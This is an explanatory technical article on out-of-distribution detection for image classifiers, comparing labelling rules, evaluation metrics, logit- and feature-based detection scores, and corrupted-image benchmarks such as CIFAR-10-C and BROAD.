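# Out-of-distribution detection on corrupted images, unusual object poses and novel classes

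## What a detector is asked to do when images change

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In computer vision the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled photographs to assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A plain classifier assigns one of these classes even to an image that belongs to none of them. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) gives the example of a phone app for dog breeds, which may label a sofa "Bull Terrier" with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and either accepts its prediction or flags the image, so that a person can look at it or the system can fall back on something safer.

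Researchers developed most detectors to catch images of unfamiliar things, and tested them on photographs of classes absent from training. But a photograph can also show a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way, such as a dog out of focus, in snow, or seen from an odd angle. Researchers don't agree on whether a detector should flag the blurred dog, and a detector's score can depend heavily on which answer they choose. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the whole task "notoriously ill-defined".

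### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score S(x) turns an image x into a single number, here a measure of suspicion, and the detector flags every image whose score reaches the threshold λ:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ; accept x if S(x) < λ.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the rule this way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a test suite for detectors. Other papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar image, but the rule is equivalent. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. The classifier's last step, the softmax, produces one probability per class, and the MSP is the largest of these. A low MSP suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it needs only a trained classifier, with no retraining. Other scores use the network's raw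 outputs or internal features.

Where to put the threshold depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a miss, and that varies from one application to the next. Researchers therefore like a grade that needs no threshold. The usual one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple reading as a probability:

AUROC = P(S(image that should be flagged) > S(image that should be accepted)).

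The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is calculated by pairing every image that should be flagged with every image that should be accepted. It is the share of pairs in which the image that should be flagged has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores does not change the AUROC, so it doesn't matter which group a paper calls "positive".

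FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, depends on which group counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of acceptable images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) sets the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, so its FPR95 is the share of bad images that the detector accepts.

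The two figures can differ so much that an FPR95 is close to useless unless its convention is stated. Suppose that 90% of the novel-class images score higher than every known-class image, and the other 10% score lower than every known-class image. To catch 95% of the novel images, the threshold must be below all the known images' scores, so the FPR95 is 100%. To accept 95% of the known images, the threshold can be near the top of their range, so only the low-scoring 10% of the novel images are accepted and the FPR95 is 10%. The AUROC is 90% in both cases.

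AUROC does not account for how rare the bad images are. If one image in a hundred is novel, a detector that flags 95% of novel-class images and 5% of known-class ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones among 10,000 images. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, instead reported average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by the additional bad images it catches. A random detector's average precision equals the proportion of bad images in the test set, so the chance level changes with the test set.

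### Changed images and new classes

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. In practice, they are test images from the same dataset, which is often CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 has small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 of its validation images as the ID test set and another 5,000 for tuning.

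Write P(x) for the distribution of images and P(y|x) for the distribution of labels y given an image. Covariate shift is a change in the first without a change in the second:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).

A blurred photograph of a dog is the standard example. Training included almost no images this blurry, so the distribution of images has shifted, but the correct label is still "dog". Noise, weather, a new camera, an unusual pose and a change of style from photograph to sketch are shifts of the same kind. When test-set builders corrupt an image artificially, they keep its original label by convention, even if the corruption is so strong that a person might hesitate over the label.

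In semantic shift, the set of classes in the shifted data, Y_test, has no overlap with the set of classes in training, Y_train. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pangolin can only give a wrong label, however sharp the photograph is.

Formal accounts of semantic shift differ slightly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that a change in the labels also changes the images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays roughly the same. An unknown animal photographed in the style of the training set nearly fits this second definition. If the training set is CIFAR-10, a house number cropped from a street photograph doesn't fit it, because the image belongs to a new class and also looks very different from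 the training images. A detector may respond to either difference.

Some images fit neither definition well. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is formally a new class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate "animal" from "vehicle", which would make the cat more like an unusual example of a known class. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) add pictures that contain two known classes at once. If a knife lies next to a hat, both labels come from training, but neither alone describes the image adequately. This matters if the system is meant to find dangerous objects.

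Researchers divide test sets for semantic shift into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD images resemble the training data or are hard for detectors, while far-OOD images are dissimilar or easy. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues sort the CIFAR-10 test sets by content. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show distinct objects such as bottles and apples, and the far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. Similarity of content is difficult to judge for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so there they sort by how well existing detectors do. SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 images chosen by hand) are near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder by construction for ImageNet-1K, whereas for CIFAR-10 this is an empirical finding.

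In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that the scale from near-OOD to far-OOD has no place for smaller shifts. In their example, a classifier separates apes from bears, a meerkat is near-OOD, and a house number is far-OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training set, or a corrupted photograph of a familiar one, is closer to the training data than either.

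### Three labelling rules

To grade a detector, someone has to decide which test images it ought to flag. Three rules are in use.

Under new-class detection, only novel classes count as OOD. The blurred dog is still a dog, so the detector should accept it whether or not the classifier names it correctly. This rule suits a system that collects examples of unknown classes. Techapanurak and Okatani describe an insect recogniser that is shown a rare species, which it could later be trained to recognise. A smudged picture of a common beetle would not help with that. The rule also fits how engineers build classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that network architectures and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) are designed to keep predictions stable under covariate shift.

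Shift detection counts every shifted image as OOD, even if its class is known. Guille-Escuret and colleagues use the name "Distribution Shift Detection" when a detector should flag a corrupted image whatever the classifier predicts. Their example uses include telling synthetic images from authentic ones and noticing attempts to fool the classifier, even when they fail. Medical imaging is another case, since a model there may have to be very conservative and answer only for images just like those in training, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. Anthony and colleagues accordingly label photographs of skin lesions as OOD when they contain ink marks or colour charts, which were absent from the training images.

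In failure detection, the detector should flag an image x exactly when the classifier's prediction f(x) differs from the true class y. The classifier can never predict a novel class, so novel-class images always count as failures. An image of a dog, whether blurred or clean, counts as a failure only if the classifier gets it wrong. Under both of the other rules, the detector should accept the clean image even then. Failure detection suits a user who wants to know when to step in. Techapanurak and Okatani give the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages, and whose operator cares less about the deterioration than about whether the classifier still works.

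Since the labels under failure detection depend on f, replacing the classifier changes the right answers. Averly and Chao use this to relate the rules to each other. If a classifier were right on every known-class image, clean or corrupted, failure detection would give the same labels as new-class detection. If it were right on every clean image and wrong on every corrupted one, the labels would be those of shift detection. Real classifiers fall in between. (Which rule a detector ought to serve is a matter of dispute, and the case for failure detection comes up again with the measurements on it.)

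### Six images, three grades

Take a classifier that knows dogs and cats, and a detector that gives six images the following suspicion scores.

| Image | Score | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean dog, classified correctly | 0.1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Clean cat, classified correctly | 0.2 | accept | accept | accept |
| Novel class, first image | 0.5 | flag | flag | flag |
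| Blurred dog, classified correctly | 0.6 | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred cat, misclassified | 0.7 | accept | flag | flag |
| Novel class, second image | 0.9 | flag | flag | flag |

New-class detection has two images to flag and four to accept, which makes eight pairs. The novel image at 0.9 scores higher than all four known-class images. The one at 0.5 scores higher than the two clean images but lower than the two blurred ones. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%.

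For shift detection, the detector should flag four images and accept two, which again gives eight pairs. The lowest score among the shifted images is 0.5 and the highest among the clean ones is 0.2, so the shifted image scores higher in every pair and the AUROC is 100%.

For failure detection, the detector should flag the misclassified blurred cat and the two novel images, and accept three others. Pairing each image to flag with each image to accept gives nine pairs, of which eight (89%) are in the right order. In the remaining pair, the novel image scores 0.5, below the correctly classified blurred dog at 0.6.

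FPR95 changes in the same way. With so few images, catching 95% of those that should be flagged means catching all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.5 under each rule. The detector then wrongly flags two of the four acceptable images under new-class detection (50%), neither of the two under shift detection (0%), and one of the three under failure detection (33%).

The detector is the same in all of these grades. A better classifier can even lower the failure-detection AUROC. If the classifier now recognised the blurred cat and the detector's scores did not change, the AUROC would fall from 89% to 75%, because a high score on that image would now be a false alarm.

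The result also depends on which images the test leaves out. Without the two blurred pictures, new-class detection also comes to 100%, since both novel images outscore both clean ones. Most tests of new-class detection leave out such images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a version that includes covariate-shifted images as ID, meaning the detector should accept them, which lowers the result in the example from 100% to 75%. Tests of failure detection involve similar choices. For corrupted images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues compare misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones, which excludes the blurred dog at 0.6. Jaeger and colleagues propose removing misclassified known-class images when the aim is to measure the response to new classes.

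### Where the rules came from

All three rules have roots in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, posted in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel tried MSP on two problems: predicting whether a classifier is wrong about an image, and predicting whether the image comes from a different distribution. MSP separated correct from incorrect classifications on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. In their speech experiments, the OOD examples included recordings of the same kind as the training data, but with airport, street or restaurant noise added. The speakers were still clearly audible, so this was covariate shift, and Hendrycks and Gimpel counted it as something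 to detect.

Later work on images mostly kept the practice of training on one dataset and treating other datasets as OOD. Ahmed and Courville argued in 2019 that this tests the wrong thing. In their view, a system should be robust to changes in the camera or image compression but flag changes in meaning, and the task determines which changes count as changes in meaning. For example, a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier but not for an object classifier. Swapping whole datasets mixes the two kinds of change, because each dataset's images also reflect how its makers collected and processed them.

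They supported this with a deliberately crude detector, a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to the pixel colours of CIFAR-10, which did not represent objects. On four of five common OOD test sets, its average precision was between about 97% and 99.8%. On the fifth, a set of cropped scene patches, many of them nearly uniform in colour, it was 58%. They then tried the detector on the test they recommended instead, which leaves one CIFAR-10 class out of training, treats that class as the anomaly, and repeats this for all ten classes. The colour model's average precision fell to 11%, where chance is about 10%. MSP, computed from classifiers trained on the other nine classes, averaged 35%.

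That is strong evidence that a detector can score well on the older test sets without recognizing new classes. Holding out a class keeps the source and processing of the images largely the same for known and held-out classes, so a detector has to respond to the object. But the hold-out test contains no corrupted images, so a detector could do well on it and still flag every blurred image of a known class, such as dogs.

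## How detection scores respond to a new class and to a corrupted image

A post-hoc detector relies almost entirely on the values the classifier computes from an image. Whether it can tell a blurred dog from an unknown animal therefore depends on how each image changes those values and which of them the score uses.

### From the image to the logits

The network's layers first turn the pixels into a feature vector h, a list of numbers on which the last layer bases its decision. In ResNet-18, a small network common in this research, the list has 512 entries. The last layer combines them into one number per class, called a logit:

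ℓ_k = w_k · h + b_k.

Here w_k is a list of weights for class k, as long as h, and b_k is a constant called the bias. The logit is large when h is long and points in roughly the same direction as w_k. The softmax then converts the logits of all C classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_C)].

Both steps lose information. With 512 features and ten classes, h can change in hundreds of independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that altered images drastically but confined the change in their features to those directions. The classifier stayed confident even though the pictures no longer looked like anything in the training data.

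Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the overall level of the logits is lost. For example, the logits (5, 4, 1) give the top class a probability of 72%, and adding 3 to each of them, to get (8, 7, 4), leaves that probability unchanged.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) sorts post-hoc detectors by where in this chain they take their input. Some use only the classifier's outputs, some use the features, and some combine the two. Nearest-neighbour detectors also need a stored bank of training features.

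### Scores computed from the logits

As before, a higher S means a more suspicious image, so the baseline is MSP with its sign reversed:

S_MSP(x) = −max_k p_k.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit:

S_MaxLogit(x) = −max_k ℓ_k.

Their reason was that ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike. A classifier may spread its probability for an ordinary photograph of one dog breed over several similar breeds, which lowers the MSP. The largest logit doesn't fall just because another logit is also high. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten well-separated classes, the change made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. For a classifier of scene photographs with 365 classes, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%,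 but a good part of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, it rose from 61% to 64%.

Yang and colleagues studied the source of such gains on ImageNet by comparing MSP with the maximum logit on their own test set of 637 new classes. The two scores ranked the novel images almost identically. The maximum logit did better (80.5% against 79.8%) because it gave more familiar-looking scores to known-class images that the classifier had misclassified. This improves new-class detection but makes failure detection worse.

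The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

S_energy(x) = −log [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_C)].

The expression after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It behaves like a smoothed maximum, never below the largest logit and never more than log C above it. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives a system's free energy. (Liu and colleagues include a temperature parameter, set here to 1.)

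The link to MSP is a one-line identity:

log(MSP) = largest logit − log-sum-exp.

Familiar images tend to have both a high largest logit and a high log-sum-exp, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and two images. The MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

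With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 51% of the novel images with MSP and 33% with energy, across six novel-class test sets. Average AUROC, which measures the whole ranking rather than a single threshold, was only one point higher with energy than with MSP (91.9% versus 90.9%), and it was lower on house numbers and textures.

The maximum logit score uses only the largest logit. Energy reflects the overall level of the logits but not how they are distributed across classes, so an image that fits two classes about equally well can get the same score as one that fits a single class. All three scores are computed from the logits, so they miss any change in the features that doesn't change the logits.

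### A clean dog, a blurred dog and a novel animal

This table shows hypothetical logits for a classifier with three classes: dog, cat and horse. In each of the last three columns, a low value means the image is suspicious.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | MSP | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean dog | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Blurred dog | 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.93 | 4 | 4.1 |
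| Novel animal | 5, 4, 1 | 0.72 | 5 | 5.3 |

MSP ranks the novel animal as the most suspicious of the three, while the largest logit and the log-sum-exp both rank the blurred dog as the most suspicious. The blurred dog's logits are exactly half those of the clean dog, so its evidence for every class is weaker, but "dog" still leads by a clear margin. The novel animal has plenty of evidence, but it is divided between dog and cat.

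No threshold on the energy score can therefore flag the novel animal and accept the blurred dog. This is a problem for new-class detection, and also for failure detection, because the classifier labels the blurred dog correctly. It does no harm in shift detection, because both pictures should be flagged and both are rated more suspicious than the clean one, whichever score the detector uses.

There is good evidence that corruption tends to shrink logits in this way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated images or added noise to them and measured the size of the signal at each layer. In the later layers, the signal shrank as the rotation or noise increased. Their explanation is that training images produce features lying mostly along the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond. A corrupted image's features lie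 partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights shrinks them, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. Eventually the fixed biases dominate the output, and the prediction drifts towards the best one possible without seeing the image, which for CIFAR-10 is about 10% for each class.

Across eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, Kang and colleagues found that predictions moved closer to this constant as the test data moved further from the training data. They also found exceptions, including adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool the network. Shrinking logits are therefore common, but a detector cannot rely on them.

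MSP loses its advantage in the example when the blur is stronger. If the dog's logits halve again, to (2, 0.5, 0.25), its MSP falls to 0.716, just below the novel animal's 0.721. With that much blur or more, every score in the table ranks the blurred dog as the strangest of the three pictures.

Measurements on real images show the same effect as the example, but it is smaller. Yang and colleagues paired artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs with images of their new classes, using 13 networks. The novel image got the more suspicious score in 55.5% of pairs with MSP, 52.3% with the maximum logit and 51.5% with energy, so even MSP, the best of the three, was close to the 50% expected by chance.

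### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based scores skip the last layer and ask how far h is from the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance to the nearest class:

S_Mahalanobis(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of training images in class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary around these averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in a direction where training images hardly vary. Suppose that there are two features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that is 2 units from the class average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. An image that is 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

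Before scoring an image, the original method also shifts its pixels slightly in the direction that makes it look more familiar. It then computes a distance at several layers and combines these distances with a logistic regression. Many later comparisons use only the final feature vector.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with a shared shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features and found that the classes were not normally distributed. Their own score needs no assumption about the shape. It first scales every feature vector to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, and then takes the distance to the k-th closest training image:

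S_kNN(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

The detector used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With the same ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it accepted 29% of novel images on average, compared with 38% for both Mahalanobis distance and energy, and 58% for MSP.

Because the vectors are scaled to length 1, z and the nearest-neighbour score would stay the same if blurring the dog image only halved h. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector did worst of the nine that Yang and colleagues tested on corrupted and novel ImageNet images. The novel image got the more suspicious score in only 39.7% of pairs. Since the score ignores length, real corruptions must also change the feature vector's direction, often moving it further from the training images than a new class does.

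Feature-based scores ignore the class weights w_k, so a change in the features can affect them even if it doesn't affect the classification. Their results can vary widely between datasets. With the CIFAR-10 classifier of Sun and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house-number images and 84% of photographs of places as in-distribution, while energy accepted 54% and 43%, respectively.

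This unevenness is the case for ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, which Wang and colleagues built to use both sources. ViM finds the main directions in which training features vary and measures r, the length of whatever part of h lies outside them. It rescales r by a constant α so that on average it is as large as the top logit, and adds it to the real logits as a logit for an imaginary "unknown" class. The softmax probability of that class is the score. For ranking images, this is equivalent to

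S_ViM(x) = α·r − log-sum-exp,

in other words, energy plus a penalty for unusual features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual r as class-agnostic, meaning that it says nothing about which class an image resembles. In the three-image example, ViM would rank the novel animal as more suspicious than the blurred dog only if its α·r were higher by about 1.2, enough to make up for its higher log-sum-exp. Nothing in the method ensures that a new class leaves a larger residual than blur.

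### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no formula of this kind is reliable, because the fault is in the classifier's training, not the score.

A classifier is trained to separate the known classes from each other, so it need not learn features that separate them from anything else. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with about 95% accuracy. It could do this without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Switching to a logit-based score does not help in such a case, because the logits are computed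 from the same features.

That experiment shows that the failure can happen in a classifier that had very little to learn. To see how much of it remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and trained an "oracle" for each. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both known and novel images, then tested on unseen images. A real detector never has the novel images in advance, so they use the oracle to estimate the best possible result and call the remaining error irreducible. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the more difficult novel classes. With a much larger network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error they attribute to indistinguishable features was still over 5%.

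Calling a linear oracle's error "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear score can sometimes do better. For example, if a single feature is −1 for one known class, +1 for the other and 0 for the novel class, a linear score can only rank images along that feature, which gives an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest class average separates known from novel images perfectly. A linear classifier is far more capable with hundreds of features, but its error still only estimates the limit.

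Even when the features of novel images differ from those of known ones, detection depends on which differences the detector uses. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all directions, most of which may be irrelevant to the novel class in question. To estimate how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues used information a detector would not have in practice. They computed the main directions of variation from known and novel images together and kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so no single selection made in advance works well for all of them. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* cites a theoretical result that a rule fitted against one OOD distribution has no general guarantee of working on another.

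Describing the training features more accurately doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix Σ in the Mahalanobis formula with the identity matrix, which turns the score into ordinary distance to the nearest class average. The fit to the known images worsened at every step, but detection of the novel classes improved.

Logit-based scores face a different objection, which is that they measure uncertainty about the label, while detection depends on the source of the image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier has low confidence in any one label even though the images are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with novel classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. A network can also be confident on images of a class it was not trained on. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles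 from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. On ImageNet, images of striped textures got confidence scores like those of known classes, and all the logit-based scores performed close to chance.

Li and colleagues doubt that a better estimate of uncertainty would fix this. One such method averages several networks and measures where they disagree, but Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited images of dogs and cats, the networks would agree completely, yet they could still be shown an airplane, which belongs to neither class. Li and colleagues are equally doubtful about outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a sample of other images.

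Results on a newer benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), support a pessimistic view of novel-class detection. Its novel images come from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, so differences in the source of the photographs give a detector little help. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, every combination of supervised network and post-hoc detector also accepted most of the novel images. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best for six of the eight networks, by small margins.

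### Replies in defence of post-hoc scores

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the input, so it reflects whether a similar image was likely in training, not only how uncertain the label is. They reason that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Since the correct logit dominates the log-sum-exp, familiar images end up with a high log-sum-exp.

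This is plausible as a tendency, and the house-number example fits it, but the training loss does not enforce it. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding any number to all the logits of an image leaves the loss unchanged and shifts the energy by that amount. Li and colleagues add that even an exact density would not be enough. If half of the training images show dogs from 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats from 10 breeds, a model that captures the frequency of each breed makes any one dog breed a hundred times less likely than any one cat breed, though neither is new.

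One defense of feature-based scores is that networks learn more than their task requires. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the Mahalanobis score that leaves out the class labels, and it performed as well as the original. The paper concludes that the score does not depend on how confident the classifier is. If so, the features contain some information that distinguishes novel images but that the classification doesn't use. Wang and colleagues' residual score also ignores the classes, and on ImageNet it did better on textures than the logit-based scores they compared. Networks may therefore keep such information even if training does not reward it, but it can still be missing for a particular new class, as it largely was for the dogs among airplanes, cats and trucks.

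Combining features and logits should help if they fail on different images. With one large ImageNet network, ViM, which combines the two, reached an average AUROC of 90.9% on four novel-class test sets, against 86.6% for the best competing score. Li and colleagues tried ViM and a simple sum of MSP and Mahalanobis distance on a range of networks, and found improvements on textures but no consistent advantage on other novel images.

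Another option is to use more of the information in the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that novel images often have flatter logits than known ones, with a lower peak and higher values elsewhere, even when the average is similar. Its score, LogitGap, is the largest logit minus the average of the rest. In the three-image example, the gap is 6.5 for the clean dog, 3.25 for the blurred dog and 2.5 for the novel animal, so the novel animal is again the most suspicious. But a dog that the network classifies as a truck with full confidence also has a large gap, so a better formula helps only where the images' logits differ.

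Some apparent failures also turn out to be mistakes in the test, so a poor result needs checking before anyone blames the method. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, and it scored an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had been trained on the supposedly novel class, and documents from that class were still among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911. This correction does little to rebut Li and colleagues, though, because Balachandran found their gap again in 19 corrected tests on documents, text and other data. A reader trained with the labels could recover the novel class with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap.

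The most practical reply to Li and colleagues is that the scores often work reasonably well. MSP's 79.8% on the new classes of Yang and colleagues is far from reliable, but it is well above the 0.537 of the three-class experiment. A network that has to tell a thousand classes apart needs many more features than one with three, and some of those features will happen to distinguish new classes too. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Their argument shows that a good result on a given new class isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that results will usually be bad.

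### How far the argument applies to corrupted images

Li and colleagues' argument mainly concerns novel classes. How strongly it applies to a mildly blurred or noisy picture of a known class depends on the labelling rule.

Shift detection requires features that change when an image is corrupted. A classifier doesn't need to record how sharp a photograph is, and engineers try to make it insensitive to such differences. If they fully succeeded, the blurred dog would have the same features as the clean one, and every score computed from them would perform at chance. Li and colleagues therefore call the use of a classifier's predictions to signal covariate shift "directly at odds" with good design. Detection is possible in practice because corruption still changes the features of real networks, as the shrinking features of Kang and colleagues show. Stronger corruptions change them more. On CIFAR-10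 images with artificial corruptions, *GEM-FI* (2026), which proposes a method of estimating uncertainty, reports that detection generally became easier as severity increased. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for mild corruption, and it should become stronger as classifiers become more robust.

In new-class detection, a score should not respond to blur. Most work on post-hoc scores now follows this rule. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), for instance, applies it to 21 detectors on 56 differently trained networks. Blur moves the features in directions that are irrelevant to whether the class is new, but a distance over all directions, such as the Mahalanobis score, includes them. When Yang and colleagues compared corrupted and novel ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis score ranked the novel image as more suspicious in only 43.6% of pairs. They saw the same sensitivity when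 they merely zoomed in on an ostrich, and even in untrained networks.

Corruption is easier to prepare for than novelty because a detector's builders can blur the training images and see which features change, whereas they can't collect examples of every future class. This partly supplies the information that the detector lacks in Li and colleagues' argument, at least for the kinds of corruption its builders thought of. Discarding the features that change might also discard the signs of a new class, and only tests on both corrupted images and new classes can show whether it does.

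The objection to measuring label uncertainty is much weaker under failure detection. When an image shows a known class, the user wants to know whether the label is right, so label uncertainty is the natural thing to measure. The detector can accept a blurred image of a dog with an MSP of 0.93, but it should flag a blurrier one that the network can barely tell from a cat. Novel classes remain a problem because they always count as failures. If dogs are a novel class and the network labels them as trucks with the same confidence it has for real trucks, no MSP threshold can flag the dogs and accept the trucks.

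## Corrupted-image test sets and whether detectors notice the corruption

Most measurements of how detectors respond to corruption use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on damaged images. Detection researchers use them to test whether a detection score separates the damaged images from clean ones. This use follows the shift-detection rule, as do all the AUROC figures here.

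### How the images are corrupted

A program takes a clean test image, applies one type of corruption at one of five severities, and saves the result with the original label. For Gaussian noise, it adds a random number to every pixel value:

x′ = x + σε,

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ grows with the severity. CIFAR-10-C starts from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K.

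ImageNet-C has 15 main types of corruption: three of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four that imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026), which presents a new detector, uses a version of CIFAR-10-C with four more: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. With 19 types at five severities, each CIFAR-10 test image has 95 corrupted versions, for a total of 950,000 images.

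The clean and corrupted sets show the same photographs, so any systematic difference in their scores must come from the corruption. Using a different dataset as the out-of-distribution set, a practice Ahmed and Courville criticised, does not isolate the cause in this way. However, severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that, at severity 5, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 55.6% of brightened ImageNet images but only 5.7% of images with Gaussian noise.

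CIFAR-10-P (P for perturbations) consists of short sequences in which a test image changes a little from frame to frame. It tests whether a classifier's prediction stays steady under small changes. Kozyra and Reinert report results for 11 kinds of perturbation. Some of these, such as noise, blur, snow and brightness, also occur in CIFAR-10-C. The main additions are geometric changes that move, rotate, tilt, shear or rescale the picture, leaving its colours and textures largely as they were.

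### BROAD and its five kinds of shift

The widest comparison of corruption with other shifts is BROAD, the test suite that Guille-Escuret and colleagues released with their paper. It has twelve test sets, all for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, and covers five kinds of shift:

- **Novel classes:** iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
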